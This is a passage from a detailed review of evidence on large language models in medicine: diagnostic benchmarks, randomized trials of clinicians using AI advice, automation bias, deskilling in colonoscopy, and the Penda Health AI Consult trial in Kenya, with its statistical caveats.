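The models were four times as accurate as doctors who worked under a severe handicap. Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from search engines, language models and every other online source of medical information, because the answers are on the internet. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in real life they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The journal picks its cases because they are hard, and even the best physician got only 41% right. The result is good evidence of how much medicine a model can remember, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with a working doctor who can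 look things up and phone a colleague.

Comparing o3 with and without the orchestrator is fairer, since the model and the rules were the same. With the orchestrator, accuracy was about the same and the cost was 69% lower. That suggests o3 already had the knowledge but gathered information wastefully. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so the study could not measure how often either version would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

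### Good final answers, poor early lists

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reached a much more negative conclusion in the same month as the *Science* paper. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. According to the Mass General Brigham press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

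The 80% figure depends heavily on the marking. Each question had several right answers, and a model passed only if it chose all of them and no wrong ones. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10). It will therefore fail about 80% of such questions while being right about most of the options. The paper's more lenient accuracy measure fits this explanation. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and questions about the differential diagnosis scored only about 8 percentage points below questions about tests.

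Rao and colleagues' pass mark can't establish their claim that the models settle too early on a single answer, because a list that is too long fails just as a short one does. They also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web search, and no physicians took the test, so nobody knows how many doctors would have passed. The study still shows that models did worst on the first stage, when little information was available, and that newer models had not closed the gap. This weakness matters because in a real clinic a diagnosis missing from the first list may never be tested for, whereas the models in this study received the next batch of facts regardless of what they had listed.

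### Errors of omission

A doctor can name the disease correctly and still harm the patient by forgetting a test. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured this kind of failure with 100 real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, eight language models listed possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a drug. Physicians edited the lists, and a panel of 29 physicians rated how much harm could come from taking or omitting each of the 4,249 actions. The researchers then scored 31 models, counting an error as severe only if every rater on the case agreed.

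The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. These are potential harms, since no patient received the advice. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of severe errors but 50.2% of errors of all severities. Part of the higher share comes from the evaluation itself, since a program that picked actions at random also made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission.

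A dummy program that always offered reassurance and no treatment made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any of the models. The comparison with doctors is also less alarming than the 22.2% figure alone. Ten internists, who could use the internet and medical references but not AI, answered 30 of the cases. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists on safety, and the internists scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models.

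Caution did not reliably make models safer. Models that recommended few doubtful actions also tended to leave out necessary ones, and GPT-5 became safer when the researchers prompted it to be less restrained. The best three-model chains, in which a second and third model reviewed the first one's advice, scored 8 points higher on safety than the best single models.

A larger version of the benchmark gives similar results. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports results on 1,100 tasks for 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that look up medical sources. Severe errors occurred in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions caused over 80% of these errors. AMBOSS, which sells one of the tools that Wu and colleagues tested, describes the tasks as the same 100 consultations plus 1,000 modified versions, so the new tasks don't represent more patients.

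*IatroBench* (2026) tested six models on a different set of scenarios and found the same pattern. All six scored worse for harm by omission than for harm by bad advice. The gap was wide even for GPT-5.2, which scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for bad advice. The main grader was Anthropic's Opus, which was also one of the models tested, so the comparison between models is less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

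### Physicians' checklists: HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. For these, 262 physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should include or avoid, and each criterion carries positive or negative points. A language model checks the reply against the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

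Suppose a checklist gives 5 points for telling the patient to go to hospital, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for using plain language, and subtracts 6 for advising the patient to stop a drug they need. A reply that tells the patient in plain language to go to hospital, but doesn't ask about other medicines, scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. If it also tells the patient to stop the drug, it scores 1 out of 10, or 10%.

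In August 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 31.6% and GPT-5 scored 46.2% on a subset of especially difficult conversations from its own test. The scores are shares of checklist points, so 46.2% does not mean that GPT-5 gave bad advice more than half the time. The figures are also well over a year old, and OpenAI was testing its own models. Rao and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type use language models to generate test cases, which raises doubts about how realistic those cases are.

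### How opposite headlines can both be true

Studies can reasonably score the same answer differently. For example, a model might be given the case of a man with weeks of fever and weight loss caused by an infected heart valve. It lists five conditions, with the infected valve third, and recommends several sensible tests but omits blood cultures, which would identify the germ. Under the emergency study's scoring, the answer succeeds because the right diagnosis is on the list. Under Rao and colleagues' scoring, it fails if the answer key has a sixth condition. Under NOHARM's, it could be a severe error of omission.

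The two studies also use different comparisons. Brodeur and colleagues compared the model with physicians who had the same information, while the 22.2% in NOHARM measures the worst model against a panel of specialists. A model can outperform a typical doctor and still fall well short of the panel, as the best models in NOHARM did. Rodman is a senior author of both papers, which suggests that the results don't contradict each other. A headline about a model "beating doctors" or "failing 80% of the time" is hard to interpret without knowing how answers were scored and who else took the test.

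### Guessing when facts are missing

A good doctor with too little information says so and asks for more. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at the company Atman Labs, argues that language models rarely do this. It cites a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers progressively removed parts of the patient's history. The models flagged that there was too little information to decide in 5.2% of cases with the full history and 13.8% with only a fifth of it, and gave an answer in the rest. Their lists of possible diagnoses did not get longer as information was removed.

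Incomplete histories are dangerous with headaches. Pain that peaked within seconds is often the clue to a bleed around the brain, and a patient may not think to mention it. With complete histories, models of the same type identified the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time.

False information also causes errors. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark of 10,932 questions on which average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when researchers added a plausible falsehood. In another study, models built their reasoning around an invented lab result or physical sign in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and on what the researchers did to prevent it. These tests used simulated patients and models older than those of late 2026, so the rates may have changed.

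## Do clinicians decide better with AI advice?

Doctors usually decide somewhat better on written cases with an LLM's advice than without it. In the trials so far, however, they have not decided better than the LLM alone, and wrong advice has made their decisions much worse. This is a problem for the usual plan of keeping a doctor in charge, which assumes that doctor and model make different mistakes and that each will catch some of the other's.

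### The 2024 trial

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the trial that most later work responds to. In December 2023 they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, either alone or with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, which came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

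The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same cases when the researchers gave it a carefully developed prompt and no doctor was involved.

The 92% is uncertain because it rests on three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors runs from 2 to 30 points. The scale also favours people who type fast, because 12 of its 19 points are for listing evidence for and against the three diagnoses and only 4 are for the final diagnosis and next steps. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). This could be a useful gain, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

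Nobody knows why the doctors gained so little from a model that did well alone. Goh and colleagues suspect poor prompting, and 14 of the 50 physicians in their trial had used an LLM once or never. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

### Trials in which the advice helped

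A trial that began one day later at the same three institutions tested how well doctors decide what to do for a patient, whereas the first tested diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes the trial, in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases. It again compared GPT-4 with ordinary resources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The extra time may explain some of the gain, and doctors in a busy clinic may not have two more minutes for each case.

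Doctors in a trial in Pakistan gained far more from AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and began with a course on using AI for all 60 physicians. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, says the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognize the AI's mistakes. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points.

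Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring but changed how doctor and model worked together. They wrote a long prompt that made GPT-4 follow a fixed routine. After the doctor pasted in the whole case, the model listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. It then produced a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and the doctor could argue with it. The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians either to see the AI's analysis first or to write their own answers before getting the AI's second opinion.

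| Trial and model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 with custom prompt (means) | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% |
| Pakistani trial, GPT-4o (means) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |

The 75% in the middle row is the second-opinion group's score on their first answers, before seeing the AI's advice. Their 7-point gain is therefore a before-and-after comparison of the same doctors, and some of it may come from looking at a case twice. The AI-first group's 10-point gain doesn't have this problem.

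### Why the pair rarely beats the AI

Suppose a doctor and an AI look at the same 100 cases. Both are right on 62, only the AI is right on 23, only the doctor is right on 8, and both are wrong on 7. The doctor alone scores 70 and the AI alone 85. If the doctor always chose correctly in the 31 cases where only one of them was right, the pair would score 93. Choosing by coin toss in those cases would give a score of about 78, better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, the doctor has to choose correctly in at least 24 of the 31.

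This is roughly the pattern in the table. It also means that the doctor's job gets harder as models improve, because cases where only the doctor is right become rarer and so harder to pick out. LUMS reports that physicians in Pakistan still outscored the AI in 31% of cases, and that these involved warning signs and context the AI seems to have missed.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors had similar overall scores whether they or the AI answered first, but on the final diagnosis and next steps the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers think each order creates a different bias. Doctors who read the AI's answer first may be drawn towards it, while the model's answer tends to shift towards the doctor's when the doctor goes first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3%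 of the time when the AI had. The prompt told the model to ignore the doctor's answers, but it didn't reliably do so.

A model's second opinion is worth much less if the doctor's first opinion has influenced it. Doctors could avoid this by writing down their view, keeping it from the model until it has answered, and then comparing the two. The German breast-screening software worked somewhat like this, since its safety alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan clear. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

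Goh and colleagues' plain chatbot raised doctors' scores by 2 points, while Everett and colleagues' structured system, which gave its own answers along with a critique, raised them by 7 to 10. The two studies used the same cases, and unaided doctors scored nearly the same in both. Everett and colleagues credit their system's design, and they may be right, but the two groups of doctors also differed. By their count, 32% of Goh and colleagues' participants were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 8% of their own. Their doctors also had to paste in the full case, whereas Goh and colleagues' doctors could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked. No group received the AI's answers without the critique, so the critique itself may have added little. In a tenth of the second-opinion cases, the model failed to show the comparison with the doctor's answers at all.

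**Telling good advice from bad.** After the AI's second opinion, doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One doctor caught the model describing a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. That sort of error is easy to catch because the right number is in the case, but an omitted diagnosis is much harder to notice. The doctors' own impressions are a poor guide to whether the advice was good, since at least 96% of them said it had raised their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

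Doctors also err in the other direction and dismiss good advice, as some clinicians in the Kenyan trial did with the tool's warnings.

**Training.** The Pakistani trial can't show that training works, because both groups took the course and only access to GPT-4o differed. A test of training would need a group of untrained doctors with the same access. The result is still often taken as evidence for training, and the paper concludes that AI education is critical. A simpler explanation for much of the 27-point gain is that the unaided doctors scored 42.6%, over 30 points below the Americans, and so had more to gain from a model that scored about 83%. The evidence that prior experience helps is also weak. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors who used LLMs more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the rest gained nothing, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

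Most of these trials used finished written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead tested advice given during a simulated consultation, while the doctor was still asking questions. It similarly concludes that the benefit depends on how the advice fits into the doctor's reasoning, and it too reports a sign of overreliance.

### When the advice is wrong

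Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment would have been better. The cleanest way to measure it is to deliberately include errors in the advice and see whether doctors follow them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

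Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the harm was confined to those three, the difference on them was about 28 points. The harm occurred even though consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants did so.

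The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. A study of 223 health professionals made that comparison. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below its starting level, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (The tenfold figure must refer to odds, because accuracy that starts above 10% cannot rise tenfold.) The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

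Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers. The radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to about 46% among the very experienced.

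Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce physicians' overreliance on AI advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three LLMs from different families produced the rating. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

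That is a decent benefit for something as simple as a coloured light, but the estimate is probably optimistic. Other models have a good chance of spotting an error that a researcher has inserted into a model's answer. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

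Studies that plant errors in the AI's advice exaggerate the problem in one respect, since no one would use a model that was badly wrong on half its cases. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen the AI be right two hundred times in a row has little reason to check the next answer.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

Doctors can catch an AI's errors only if they can still do the work themselves. In a survey reported by Scientific American in July 2026, 77% of US physicians said they worry about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The study that did most to raise this concern came from four colonoscopy centres in Poland.

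During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In late 2021 the Polish centres installed software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched itself on for some days and off for others, at random. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done on "off" days in the three months after.

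The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that three months of part-time AI use reduced their detection rate by about a fifth.

The fall has several other possible explanations. The days with AI were chosen at random, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after installation. On January 1, 2022, between the two periods, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. This freed capacity, so the centres took more people off their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between patients seen promptly and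 patients from a waiting list. The reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients, and there was no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

The results with AI switched on are another reason for doubt. After installation, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be chance. Randomized trials suggest that such software adds about 8 percentage points. Detection may have been lower even with AI's help because the later patients had fewer adenomas. The data also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues prefer, that doctors' unaided performance dropped and the software made up only part of the loss. They suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom using AI had already made worse.

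The two centres that started highest fell furthest, so some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per examination was nearly the same before (0.062) and after (0.063).

Later studies have mostly not found that AI use erodes doctors' skills. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre that had detection software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving there. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the groups were not fully comparable. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers concede that the group examined without AI had more invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%),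 which they attribute to unmeasured differences between patients. They consider the studies of deskilling too varied to support firm conclusions.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a better design for this purpose. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

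| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. Their odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with a modest loss but not one as large as the Polish odds ratio of 0.69. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, and afterwards their rate was still higher than at the start. But adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), so there is no clear sign that they lost skill or learned anything lasting.

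The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom was also senior author of the Polish study, point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. If the Polish fall was real, doctors used to AI prompts may have become less attentive without them, and the effect might fade once the prompts stop for good. That would be less worrying than lost skill, but no better for patients examined when the system is down.

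None of this settles the question for doctors who learn with AI from the start, and trainees gain the most from using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis of five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI software raised these endoscopists' detection rate. It identifies their later performance without the software as the priority question for future research.

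## Has AI advice improved patients' health in routine clinics?

AI advice may have improved patients' health slightly in routine clinics, but nobody has demonstrated it. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. An LLM there improved clinicians' notes and probably some of their decisions, but a randomized trial of nearly 10,000 patients did not establish that it reduced treatment failures.

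### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor after three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda added an LLM called AI Consult to its electronic records in February 2024. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version, which had a single button and let the officer choose one of four kinds of feedback.

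Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, asked physicians to review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 answers (7.8%). Officers adopted it, fully or partly, in 67 of these cases, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm. Officers changed nothing after 62% of all answers. Some errors came from local shorthand, as when the model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision but the officer meant "fair general condition".

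Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that officers no longer had to ask for advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the new version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The officer types the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines into separate fields. Each time the officer leaves a field, the software sends everything typed so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of what should trigger each level of alert. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

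The officer can ignore a green tick or a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, even if they change nothing. Penda valued speed above the deeper reasoning of slower models because officers in early tests found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. Njeri says she would have sent the child home on any other day, and she credits AI Consult with the referral that led to a diagnosis of a heart defect. AI Consult's model, GPT-4o, can't hear a heartbeat, so its advice depends on the officer examining the patient properly and typing in the findings.

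### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared about 40,000 visits. They had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which officers had the tool. From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking patient histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

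According to the study, one diagnostic error was avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. This implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These are large gains for a cheap tool, but the raters still found a meaningful treatment error in about half of the visits with AI.

Coaching probably accounts for part of the improvement. In February, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion for the tool at each clinic and showed officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool. It stayed at about 40% among the others, for whom the software ran silently.

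Ratings of notes are weaker evidence than health outcomes because the rater sees only what the officer typed. AI Consult prompts officers to type more, and by the end of the study their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note looks like better care even if the officer asked the same questions and gave the same drugs, which may explain why errors in history-taking fell the most. A note can also be coherent but wrong if the officer missed something a better examination would have found.

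The raters also often disagreed about whether a record contained a treatment error. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Since about half of the records contained such an error, two physicians would have agreed about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random disagreement of this kind is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one, so it doesn't explain the result, but it does make the absolute error rates hard to trust.

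Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere is also a poor measure of their health. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

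Two patients whose cases Penda reviewed had died, one in the group with the tool and one in the group without it. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer without the tool, while the software ran in the background and produced red alerts that nobody could see. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw an officer who had the tool. The software repeatedly recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not always display properly in those early weeks, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the advice itself caused harm.

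OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and had staff among the researchers, which is another reason to want an independent test.

### When the rater has examined the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether better-rated notes mean better care. From January to May 2025, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. An early software error always showed the original plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings for the 491 later patients. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia provided an objective check.

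After receiving the feedback, workers revised their diagnoses in 41% of cases and their prescriptions in 54%, and they overwhelmingly said that it helped. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans called for fewer malaria tests that would have been negative but more such tests for urinary infection and anemia, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

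The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones.

AI Consult may still be useful, since the workers in Kano mainly train for community outreach and basic care, and they said they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. But the Kano study shows that people reading notes can prefer AI-assisted plans even when someone who has met the patient sees hardly any difference. The fall in rated errors at Penda is therefore a reason to run a trial, but not good evidence that patients there got better.

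### The randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran that trial at all 16 Penda clinics from April 22 to July 16, 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomized officers instead of patients because officers could apply what they learned from the alerts to patients they treated without the tool. The tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the researchers added no incentives to follow its advice. They enrolled 9,691 patients, who did not know which group they were in.

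Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. Treatment failure meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group. This outcome is a much closer measure of health than a rating of notes, but not a pure one, because it includes inappropriate prescriptions, which may do no harm.

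The analysis covered 9,347 patients after losses and exclusions. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests a benefit from AI but does not establish one.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The raw rates and the adjusted ratio conflict because the share of patients who saw an officer with AI varied by clinic. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585, and at Zimmerman, the largest site, 1,088 and 401. If the clinics where officers with AI saw most of the patients also had higher failure rates for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the AI group would look worse overall even if AI helped in every clinic.

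An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3%) | 16 in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

Within each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with AI. In the combined figures it is higher with AI, because most of the AI patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often, whoever provides it. Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model mostly compares patients within the same clinic, and it also allows for some officers having worse results than others.

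The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it rests on little data. There were 196 failures across 16 clinics, or about 12 per clinic. At a 2% failure rate, Kawangware's 24 patients would have about half a failure on average, so it adds almost nothing to the comparison. The estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

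Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A small benefit seems more likely than none, but a reader who expected no effect before the trial has no strong reason to change their mind.

### Better decisions, and warnings that officers did not follow

The secondary results are more favorable. Physicians on the panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with AI had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* takes its title from this result. The claim is fair, but it again relies on ratings of notes, which have the weakness that the Nigerian study exposed.

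More specific measures of care were mostly similar with and without AI. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without. The researchers found no clear difference in how officers handled malaria drugs, high blood pressure or malnutrition in children. Patients were equally satisfied, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases, which leaves 716 unjustified responses. At most 82 of these were to neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 were to sound advice. Neglect of good warnings was probably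 a bigger problem here than automation bias, and this may be one reason why better advice did not clearly improve patients' health.

Spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71 per patient with AI and $3.85 without, an adjusted difference of 15 cents (confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). Running the LLM cost 4 cents, not counting the software, records system and training. The researchers decided to examine spending only after the trial. The saving may come from cheaper antibiotics, since prescribing rates for fever barely differed.

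Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups shared clinics and could talk to each other, and a software error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Penda also audits its care regularly, so it had less room to improve than many clinics. On the other hand, Penda had good records, reliable software and a year's experience with the tool, so researchers are unlikely to find a much more favorable place to introduce one. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the study.

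### Why rare events need so many patients

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for advice that officers fully followed one time in five. The usual formula shows how quickly the required numbers grow for smaller effects:

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the rate of the event without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% risk of a false positive if AI makes no difference and 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The gap between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

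Two allowances then make the trial bigger. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra one adds less information, and Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their numbers by 1.5 to compensate. They also allowed for losing 10% of patients. Applying the same allowances to three possible effects gives:

| Effect to detect | Without AI | With AI | Patients per group, by formula | Whole trial, with allowances |
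|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures halve | 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| Treatment failures fall by a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 36,000 |
| Hospital stays and deaths fall by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | 54,800 | 183,000 |

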